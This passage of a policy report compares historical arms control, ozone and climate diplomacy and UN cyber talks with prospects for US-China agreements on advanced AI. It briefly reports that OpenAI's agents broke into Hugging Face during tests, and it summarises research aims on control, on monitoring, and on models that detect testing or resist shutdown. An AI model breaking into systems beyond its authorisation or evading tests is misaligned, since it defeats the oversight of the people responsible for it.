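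Baruch cared most about sanctions. In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said "There must be no veto" to protect states that broke their promises. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called this "unrealistic". Removing the veto may also have been unnecessary because, as Wallace and others pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the other states could respond however they liked, including by war, whatever the Security Council did. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, so he had little room to compromise.

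The order of the steps was the hardest problem. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs only after the controls were working and penalties were in place. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the Americans should be allowed to keep making them in the meantime. The American government was demobilising its army and feared Soviet troops in Europe, so it would not surrender the bomb before adequate controls were in place, according to OSTI's *International Control*. Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each government proposed an order that would have protected itself and left the other exposed.

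Moscow did soften its stated position. In November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, got Stalin's permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on their telegrams, cautions that neither man necessarily thought an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

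At the end of December, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, which never adopted it.

### Why high priority was not enough

By early 1946 almost everyone involved thought the bomb was extremely important. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that this made radical ideas respectable. The public had seen what the bomb did to two cities and had just lived through a terrible war, and prestigious scientists campaigned for international control. Even hard-headed officials gave the idea some support, though they quickly dropped it when relations with Moscow worsened.

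Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes might each have been enough. They doubt that better-informed or better-organised negotiators would have succeeded, and think success would have required very different circumstances, such as roughly equal military power, a less ambitious Soviet Union, or leaders who worried much more about an arms race.

The failure to agree on international control of the atomic bomb is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that diplomacy on advanced AI only needs more attention from leaders. But international control itself never quite became a priority. The bomb was urgent to Washington and Moscow partly because they wanted to have it, and although governments discussed it at the highest level and bargained over it, neither side gave up an important interest to reach a deal.

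Many American officials were also too confident in their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. It took four years, testing one in August 1949. If officials had expected this, they might have valued an agreement more, although Stalin would still have had to accept it. Trump's claim in September 2026 that the United States leads China in AI "by a lot" could similarly discourage bargaining, whether or not it is true.

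Zaidi and Dafoe warn against relying too heavily on one historical case, and some of the differences they list favour AI diplomacy. Today's great powers know more about each other, and their political and economic systems are less opposed. The United States and China also both have advanced AI companies, which might make an even exchange easier to find than in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb.

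*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames the failure on countries' resistance to giving up sovereignty and describes the power they would have surrendered as largely symbolic. That seems wrong for 1946, when Moscow would have had to reveal its uranium and laboratories, and Washington would eventually have lost a weapon it relied on to defend Europe. A more useful lesson comes from Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), which suggests that partial, targeted measures may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The next twenty years of nuclear diplomacy largely support this.

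### Fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was about 15 megatons, two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose 23 crew members developed radiation sickness. One died that September.

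The accident harmed people who had no part in the arms race. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing a month later, and tens of millions of people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Over the next few years, scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and in children's teeth. American and Soviet citizens were breathing and eating debris from their own governments' tests, so a test ban would reduce their exposure even if the arms race continued.

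Talks on a test ban opened in Geneva in 1958, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. The following month it set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. Public anger had pushed the governments into talks, but they had not agreed on how to check each other's compliance.

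### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. For thirteen days, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to end the crisis without a war. Their formal messages took hours to send, translate and decode, so Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on Radio Moscow.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline on 20 June 1963, and it began working on 30 August. It used teleprinters instead of telephones because written messages are harder to misunderstand. American negotiators had proposed a rapid link between leaders during disarmament talks in 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis gave both governments a reason to adopt the idea.

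A hotline is unusually easy for rivals to agree on because neither side has to disclose anything in advance or trust the other to keep a promise, and each decides for itself when to use it. The AI incident channel of 2026 is a bigger commitment if it obliges governments to report certain events. But its slow start is less alarming given that the hotline took ten weeks to go from agreement to operation, and the AI channel had had less time than that by mid-November.

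### Why the test ban stopped at the ground

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, mainly because neither side could reliably detect them from outside the other's territory.

A nuclear explosion in the air releases radioactive particles that drift across borders. American aircraft discovered the first Soviet test in 1949 by collecting such particles over the Pacific. Distant microphones can pick up an underwater explosion because sound travels so far in water. A test in a sealed underground chamber usually leaves only a tremor. In the early 1960s, a seismologist far away could not reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake, so being sure required inspecting the site.

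In talks on a nuclear test ban, the United States and Britain wanted the right to investigate tremors on Soviet soil that might have been underground tests. The Americans first asked for about twenty visits a year and came down to seven, but Khrushchev, who regarded inspection as a cover for spying, offered three at most. The two sides never agreed on a number. When negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty in July 1963, they finished it in less than two weeks.

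The missile crisis probably made both leaders more eager to show that they could reach agreements, but it was not the only reason they agreed to a partial test ban in 1963. The Americans and British had offered a partial ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and Moscow had rejected it. By the following summer, Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China and had more reason to improve relations with Washington. Both sides had also just finished large series of atmospheric tests.

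The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. To win support in the Senate, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, and both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before it. The ban dealt with the harm that had upset the public, while the dangerous competition continued out of public view. This case gives reason to doubt that work on near-term harms will lead to limits on advanced AI.

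### The treaty against other countries' bombs

The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to agree on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries than on limiting their own. By 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons, and neither superpower wanted many more countries to follow. Their main dispute was whether American plans to share nuclear forces with allies would give West Germany access to the bomb. Once the Americans dropped those plans, the two governments could write a joint draft, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

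The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides countries into two groups. Those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may not help others to acquire one, and they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members forgo nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology. The superpowers set no date for their own disarmament and admitted no inspectors to their weapons plants.

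The 1968 bargain did not limit the capabilities the rivals valued most, which is roughly what sceptics of arms control would expect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, mocks the idea that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical to their aims. It also argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement. The record up to 1968 supports much of the first claim, though the two rivals later gave up a whole class of modern missiles.

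The nearest AI equivalent to the 1968 bargain would be joint action to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, the part of the agenda Bessent has stressed. Both governments would gain from it without having to slow down.

### What inspectors must and must not see

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a more general account of these limits. Arms races are expensive, and two states could often keep the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to build fewer weapons. The usual explanation for their failure to do so is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state could remove its rival's fear by allowing inspections, but inspectors may also learn other things, such as where the state's weak points are.

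A deal can therefore work only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather break the deal and use what it has learned to its advantage.

Their condition for a deal without inspections can be written, leaving out the discounting of future benefits, as

[*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*] × *R* ≥ *s* × *G* − *k*

Here *s* is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and *d* is the chance that the rival detects the arming if it has not yet succeeded. *R* is the benefit of the deal, which the cheater loses once the arming is no longer secret. *G* is the cheater's gain from having the new weapons, and *k* is the cost of cheating. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

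Suppose, using invented numbers, that *s* is 0.2, *R* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1. The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5, and the expected loss is 2 + 8*d*. The deal holds if the rival would detect an attempt at least 37.5 per cent of the time. If satellites can achieve that rate, nobody has to admit an inspector. Otherwise the deal needs inspections, and the second condition may rule the deal out.

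The example also shows why speed matters. If secret arming had a 50 per cent chance of success in each period, the expected gain would rise to 14, while the loss could never exceed 10. Even perfect detection would then come too late. Coe and Vaynman set this possibility aside by assuming that a state can react quickly to what it sees. That assumption may be less safe for AI, if a few months of secret work could produce a decisive lead.

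Their cases fit the theory well. In the 1920s and 1930s the naval powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were almost impossible to hide. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because a factory that made passenger planes could soon make bombers. Britain also opposed inspections because they would have exposed how poorly it was armed. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors who wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that guarded him, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. By 1996 he had no weapons programme left to hide, but American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had one.

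Better monitoring technology can ease the problem. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made the difference between failed talks on a freeze of strategic weapons in 1964 and the first agreement on strategic arms in 1972. Mobile missiles were harder to monitor because they could evade satellites by moving at night. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American experts devised a sensor for a Soviet factory's gate that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing anything about the permitted ones.

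Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the technical side of verification matters only once both governments are open to a deal in principle. That willingness can appear unexpectedly. Vaynman's later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, finds that changes of leadership and other domestic upheavals can make agreements between adversaries possible.

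### Checking chips and training runs

The hope of verifying AI agreements rests mainly on hardware. Developers have trained the most capable models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that this makes chips a reasonable counterpart to nuclear material. Chips are in one way easier to control, because many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

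Belfield proposes to build the checks up gradually. Developers would first notify their own government before any training run above a set size, such as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each advanced chip would be registered under an identity number, and auditors would randomly check that chips were where their owners said. They could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor would not learn what it was calculating.

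An international agency would later check that each country enforced such rules, and countries that refused would not be allowed to import advanced chips. Belfield expected all this to take years or decades and thought the first steps had already happened. One of them was the American order that required companies to report large training runs, but Trump then revoked it in January 2025.

Counting chips could help inspectors detect large training runs. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can do up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a format commonly used for training. If chips run at 40 per cent of that speed in practice, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 of them for 100 days. The American export rule of November 2026 lets Chinese customers use up to about 758 H100s at a foreign data centre without a licence, and the same run would take more than ten years on that many. But 39 data centres,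 each just under the limit, could finish it in 100 days if they could work together efficiently, so inspectors would also have to know who was using the smaller sites.

Even a perfect register of chips would help only if both governments trusted it. A chip that reports its location to an auditor might also report it to a spy or a missile planner. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market, after American legislators had proposed location tracking. A neutral agency could hold the information, as Coe and Vaynman suggest for weapons. But they note that the CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

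### Where chips differ from uranium

Most uranium goes to a small number of power stations and weapons plants, but the chips that train an advanced model are also used to answer customers' questions, recommend films and help design medicines. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma states face when a technology has both military and civilian uses and they want to curb one without losing the other. A large data centre is hard to hide, but its purpose is hard to determine, as was that of an aircraft factory in the 1930s.

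The amount of computing power that matters also keeps changing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and it can plan inspections around that figure for decades. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls as programmers find better methods. A limit on training runs would have to fall too, and would gradually apply to more companies and universities. Belfield accepts that the approach would be much less effective if algorithms improved a great deal, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

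A trained AI model is also easy to copy, whereas a country that steals a bomb design still needs plutonium. Chip controls would do little to stop someone from stealing a model, and running it usually takes far fewer chips than training it. Belfield cites an assessment that in 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels, which would probably keep out criminal gangs and dishonest employees.

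Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference between the nuclear and AI races. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, so it can accept a limit on them. Nobody has identified a point beyond which advances in AI would add similarly little. A state that expects every further advance to be useful will expect to give up something useful under any limit, however well inspectors can check it.

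The split between nuclear tests in the air and those underground may still be a useful guide to what governments could agree on first. Once a company releases a model, any government can test it without permission, so a promise to meet safety standards before release would be fairly easy to check. Checking a promise about models that companies train and use only internally would require access to their data centres and records. A first agreement is therefore more likely to cover released models. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of unreleased models, so such an agreement would not have applied to the clearest loss of control so far.

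## Whether scientific warnings can move governments before the harm

Governments first acted to protect the ozone layer when the danger to it was still a theory. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to limit CFCs, which were profitable, before anyone could identify a person who had been harmed. The danger of the atomic bomb, by contrast, was obvious after Hiroshima without expert explanation. If scientists' warnings led to the ozone agreement, they might also move governments to act on advanced AI before a disaster.

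### From a theory to a treaty

For decades, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. The chemicals seemed close to ideal because they don't burn or poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the stability of CFCs made them dangerous. Almost nothing destroys CFCs near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where the sun's radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer.

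American consumers reacted to the warnings about CFCs before their government did. Sunstein (2007) reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that they cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, when the United States accounted for nearly half of global CFC use. In 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most CFC sprays, and Canada and some Nordic countries took similar steps. Sunstein thinks this was fairly easy because people can readily picture skin cancer and do without spray cans.

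Most European governments, which had large CFC producers to protect, settled for voluntary codes. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that his delegation once came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

The American government then lost interest as well. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from more than 10 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). DuPont, the largest CFC producer, stopped paying for research on alternatives. At international talks in 1982, American delegates suggested that they would not have banned the sprays had they known then what they knew now. The government returned to the subject in 1983, when it asked other countries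 to copy its ban, which would have cost Americans very little.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory |
| 1978 | The United States bans most CFC sprays |
| March 1985 | States sign the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica |
| September 1986 | A coalition of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs accepts international controls |
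| December 1986 | Formal negotiations on controls begin |
| September 1987 | States sign the Montreal Protocol, which is to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century |
| March 1988 | An international scientific panel reports ozone losses over the populated northern hemisphere |

### What the ozone hole can and cannot explain

The Antarctic "ozone hole" became public too late to explain the spray-can bans or the Vienna Convention. But IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* points out that the convention dealt with research, cooperation and monitoring and contained no controls. Eleven years of warnings had therefore produced some national bans and an international promise to keep studying the problem. States agreed to halve production two years and four months after the hole became public so, judging by the dates alone, the hole looks important.

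Benedick disagrees, calling the Montreal Protocol preventive action rather than a response to harm. He says most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly during the negotiations, because their models had not predicted it and it might have had natural causes. The evidence that convinced him came in March 1988, six months after the signing.

Maxwell and Briscoe think the hole mattered anyway, as "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". A hole alarmed people as a downward trend never had, and campaigners demanded immediate cuts while scientists were still arguing about the hole's cause. The two accounts are compatible, because negotiators may have kept the hole out of their scientific case while the publicity made their governments more willing to settle.

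An earlier report of the same damage had no such effect. In an oral history interview held by the American Institute of Physics, a scientist recalled that at a 1984 meeting in Greece, a Japanese researcher, Chubachi, had presented measurements showing a large ozone loss at an Antarctic station. Hardly anyone paid attention, because the measurements came from one place and he could not explain them.

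Governments agreed to the ozone treaty before there were known victims, but after the frightening discovery of the ozone hole. The treaty is therefore not a clear example of experts succeeding without a shock. The hole meets most of Birkland's criteria for a potential focusing event, though the damage was over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives.

Science continued to influence the Montreal Protocol after 1987. Governments had arranged for expert panels to review the evidence regularly. Within a few years, governments replaced the planned cuts with a complete phase-out and extended the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90.

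### Scientists, diplomats and DuPont

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Peter Haas (1992), whose general account of epistemic communities appeared in the same journal issue, gave most of the credit for the rules on these chemicals to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, he argued that its members affected both the timing and the strictness of the rules, mainly by influencing the United States and DuPont. Once those two had moved, the situation changed for other governments and companies.

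Benedick's account from inside the delegation largely supports this. He describes a study in which about 150 scientists from several countries produced nearly 1,100 pages on the state of the ozone layer, which gave opposing governments a common set of facts. But he also shows that the effort nearly failed in 1987, when some officials in the Reagan administration tried to reverse the American position and remove him as negotiator. They argued, among other things, that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. The resulting ridicule helped persuade President Reagan to confirm the original position himself.

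Sunstein gives more weight to a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which concluded that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost. On these figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. In the earlier model of two states choosing between racing and restraint, this is the case where restraint is better whatever the rival does. The scientists showed the American government where its interest lay, and did not have to persuade it to trust a rival.

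Maxwell and Briscoe's account centres on DuPont's commercial interests. CFCs had earned poor profits since the late 1970s, partly because the American spray-can ban had left factories underused. American producers had also lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban, so they had reason to want European competitors under the same rules. DuPont had already identified possible substitutes, which it expected to sell at five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. Customers would not pay that while CFCs were freely available, so the substitutes would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs.

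DuPont had been earning little from CFCs for years before it accepted a global limit in 1986, so profit doesn't explain the timing. That June, two of its own scientists ran the standard models and found that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone. The company also expected strict American rules if it did nothing. The science doesn't fully explain DuPont's decision, because European producers could read the same research and still resisted. DuPont probably needed both a reason to worry about CFCs and another product to sell.

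Experts may not have to agree completely before governments act. Grundmann's *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) disputes the official story that scientists prevailed by presenting a united view. The 1988 panel agreed that ozone was declining but, in his reading, not on the causes. Benedick says the panel put the role of CFCs beyond dispute. Either way, governments had already signed the treaty by then.

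### How climate change reached leaders

Climate change reached leaders even faster than ozone depletion had. In October 1985 scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, and concluded that greenhouse gases could warm the world more in the first half of the 21st century than at any time in human history. They advised governments to start considering a treaty. In June 1988 more than 300 scientists and officials met in Toronto. They compared the possible consequences of changing the atmosphere to those of nuclear war and called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005.

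A severe drought in North America helped the scientists at Toronto. A few days earlier, the climate scientist James Hansen had told the US Senate that global warming had begun.

That November, two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Benedick had proposed such a body in the summer of 1987, modeled on the ozone assessments. To his surprise, some of the officials who had opposed him over ozone supported the idea, because they expected it to give governments more control over the science. Environmental groups feared it would do exactly that. Benedick thinks the IPCC's later work proved both sides wrong.

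Governments began negotiating in February 1991, and more than 150 of them signed the UN climate convention at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. A scientists' meeting had led to a treaty within seven years, and climate change had moved from barely mentioned to negotiated on the scale of four degrees of diplomatic standing.

The convention's aim was to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but it did not require any country to cut its emissions by a set amount. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5 per cent, but the United States never ratified it. By 2005, the deadline for the Toronto target, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about a third higher than in 1988.

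### What made ozone easier

Cost is the most obvious difference between the ozone and climate cases. Governments had to persuade a few companies to replace CFCs, but they had to persuade almost everyone to pay for a different kind of energy. Grundmann notes that CFCs were a small part of the world economy and that five companies in four countries dominated their production. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, farms, vehicles, buildings and factories everywhere. Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, also stressed that many more activities cause climate change and that addressing it requires many more measures.

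Climate change and ozone depletion also threatened different people. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that the countries with the highest emissions per person had little selfish reason to make large cuts, because poorer countries nearer the equator were likely to suffer the worst effects. The main countries producing ozone-depleting chemicals, however, expected cancers among their own people.

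| | Ozone layer | Climate change around 1992 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of limits | Low | High | Disputed, but the leading governments expect it to be high |
| Main actors | Five companies in four countries | Nearly every country and industry | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| Substitutes | Within reach by 1986 | Expensive | None for the most capable general systems; narrower tools for some tasks |
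| Organised opposition | Strong until American producers changed sides | Strong and lasting | Companies divided; the US government opposed to global limits |
| Danger to the producing countries | High | Lower than for many poorer countries | High, if the warnings are right |

Advanced AI resembles ozone depletion in that it has few producers and endangers their own countries, but it resembles climate change in what governments would expect to give up. The resemblance to climate change probably matters more at the moment, because neither Washington nor Beijing believes a safer substitute would give it the same military and economic advantages.

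The comparison suggests that rules about safeguards have better prospects than limits on capability. If a company develops a good way to control its systems, a law requiring such methods could give it an advantage over less careful competitors, much as a limit on CFCs helped DuPont. A company that agreed to stop training more capable models would have no comparable substitute to sell.

The American spray-can ban also shows how national rules can create support for international ones. American producers had lost business to foreign competitors, and a global agreement offered a way to put those competitors under the same restrictions. If one country put strict rules on its AI companies, they would have a similar reason to want the rules applied abroad. They would also have a reason to lobby for repeal, which may be easier than getting other countries to adopt the rules.

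### How far AI experts agree

Ozone negotiators had unusually clear scientific advice. Benedick said in 2001 that they knew severe ozone loss would probably have deadly effects worldwide within decades, whereas climate scientists could not say when or where serious effects would occur. AI experts disagree even about whether the gravest danger is real.

Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the largest survey in late 2023, before much of the recent progress, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 per cent or more. Yet about two-thirds thought AI more capable than people was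 more likely to have good results than bad ones. Ministers could therefore quote the survey accurately in support of either regulating AI or speeding it up.

A smaller survey by Severin Field, published in 2025, suggests one reason for the disagreement. Of 111 AI professionals, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. This idea is central to the argument about loss of control, so many experts who share the worry haven't examined the main argument for it, and neither have some who dismiss it. Haas defines an epistemic community as having shared beliefs about causes, which AI researchers as a whole don't have.

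Smaller groups of specialists have gone further towards agreement. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, was chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written with the help of more than 100 experts. It reviewed the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well existing safeguards work, but did not recommend policies. According to the report, current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control that people could not reverse, but were improving in relevant ways. It also recorded wide disagreement about how likely such a loss of control was.

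Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in shows how quickly a yearly report on AI can need updating, though it doesn't refute the February assessment, because OpenAI was able to contain the agents. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, as Bengio confirmed to *Time*. The ozone negotiators, by contrast, had the advantage of American support, since the government had helped pay for the science and then pressed other countries to act on it.

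### What the Singapore Consensus covers

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is the closest thing to an agreed research programme across the rival countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew it up after a meeting in Singapore in May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others at Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Staff of government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea and of a Chinese state research academy also contributed, but no US government body appears in the list of contributors.

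Bengio and colleagues sort the research into four areas:

- *Risk assessment*: measuring how likely and how severe a harm is.
- *Development*: building systems that behave as their designers intend.
- *Control*: monitoring systems in use and intervening when necessary.
- *Societal resilience*: preparing hospitals, networks and other institutions for failures and misuse. This became a separate area in 2026 because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

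Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a practical problem. They want tests that still work on models that can detect when they are being tested. Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, and the contributors want ways to check whether the supervising system is trustworthy. They also call for "red lines" clear enough for an evaluator to tell when a system has crossed one.

The case for cooperation rests on what Bengio and colleagues call areas of mutual interest. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash can frighten passengers away from both. American and Chinese laboratories could share some methods of testing models without revealing what makes the models powerful. Such sharing fits the kind of narrow agreement the two governments reached in 2026, and the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected is an obvious place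 to start.

The Singapore Consensus records agreement on what to study, but it describes itself as "not a policy document" and leaves policy research out of its scope. The ozone scientists' conclusions pointed to cutting production of certain chemicals, which a treaty could express in numbers. Later the scientists could also name a target, because ozone over Antarctica had collapsed once chlorine passed two parts per billion. A minister who accepts everything in the Singapore Consensus will know which research to fund but not what to demand of another country, because AI researchers can't yet give negotiators a comparable figure.

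A lack of research may not be the main problem, and people who think the obstacle is a lack of political will would agree. Bengio and colleagues write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

### Warnings from the people who build it

Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from the companies that sell it, whereas the ozone warnings began with two university chemists, Molina and Rowland. A senior DuPont executive told the Senate that their theory was "purely speculative". When the company accepted limits twelve years later, its admission carried weight because it had disputed the theory for so long.

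European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough with CFC substitutes and wanted a treaty that would let it profit from them. Officials who suspect that Anthropic or OpenAI stands to gain from its own warnings are making a similar inference. The producers were partly right, since DuPont did hope to gain, but the treaty still protected the ozone layer. A company's motives are a good reason to check its claims, but not to reject a rule that would reduce the danger regardless of who proposed it.

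Exaggeration is a more serious problem. Benedick insisted that his delegation never overstate the science, so that opponents couldn't use exaggerations against it. He thinks some climate campaigners forgot this after the hot summer of 1988. Magazines showed the Empire State Building under water, the next summers were more normal, and public interest fell.

His contrast is slightly too simple. In 1986 a leading ozone campaigner, David Doniger, warned of an emergency that would make Chernobyl look like a rubbish fire, and this did not obviously harm the treaty. The cost of replacing fossil fuels would probably have blocked deep cuts in the 1990s however carefully campaigners had spoken. Still, predictions with short deadlines are risky. Bengio and colleagues write that a major AI-assisted biological attack "may be possible within months or years". Newspapers can easily drop the "may", and if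 several years pass without such an attack, officials may start to discount better-supported warnings as well.

Developers can make their own warnings more credible by giving something up themselves. DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but it decided for itself what counted as credible. In early March 1988 its chairman still told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after the international panel had reported, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. The AI companies that signed the Seoul pledge in 2024 likewise set their own thresholds for stopping. The Singapore contributors want researchers to develop agreed thresholds and access for outside evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to keep finding the evidence insufficient.

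## Whether years of talks lead to rules

Governments have discussed hacking at the United Nations since 1998 and autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. Neither set of talks has produced a treaty on what states themselves may do. The US-China AI dialogue could easily fail to produce one too. Whether it would still be worthwhile depends on what the older talks achieved without a treaty.

### Cyber security at the UN

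In 1998 Russia proposed a General Assembly resolution on information technology and international security. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, perhaps because it did little more than ask governments for their views. Russia hoped eventually to get a treaty. American officials suspected that it wanted to restrain US military hacking and win approval for censorship, since the Russian idea of "information security" included protection from unwelcome ideas.

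From 2004, small groups of government experts took over the work, and they could issue a report only if all members agreed. The first group did not reach agreement. A later group accepted in 2013 that international law applies to what states do online. In July 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. Under these norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack the teams that respond to cyber emergencies, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful attacks.

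Five months later, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors eventually charged officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack. If the charge is right, Russia ignored a norm that its own expert had just helped to write.

Talks in the next group broke down in June 2017. The United States and its allies wanted the group's report to confirm that the right of self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyberattacks. Cuba's expert objected that this would help turn the internet into a battlefield. A year later the Assembly set up two rival forums: an expert group proposed by the United States, and a working group proposed by Russia and open to every member. Despite this split, both forums reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the norms.

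A second open working group set up a directory of officials whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident. In July 2025 its members agreed to replace the group with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which also decides by consensus. After 27 years, the talks had produced some voluntary norms, a directory and a permanent place to meet. The UN also has a binding convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, but it is about catching criminals and doesn't limit hacking by governments.

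### The 2015 deal on commercial theft

The United States and China quickly reached a more specific cyber deal in 2015. American officials had complained for years that Chinese military hackers were stealing trade secrets and passing them to Chinese companies. The two governments spied on each other, but the United States wanted China to accept a distinction between spying for national security and stealing for business.

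Talks alone had not achieved this. The two countries set up a working group on cyber issues in 2013, and China suspended it in May 2014 when American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let the government impose sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from stolen secrets. At the end of August, weeks before Xi Jinping's state visit, newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of urgent talks.

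Obama and Xi announced the result on 25 September. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of trade secrets meant to give its companies a commercial advantage. Each would answer the other's requests for help with investigations. Ministers would review progress twice a year, and there would be a hotline for disputes that lower officials could not settle. The deal did not cover ordinary espionage, such as the recent theft of records on more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, which American officials blamed on China.

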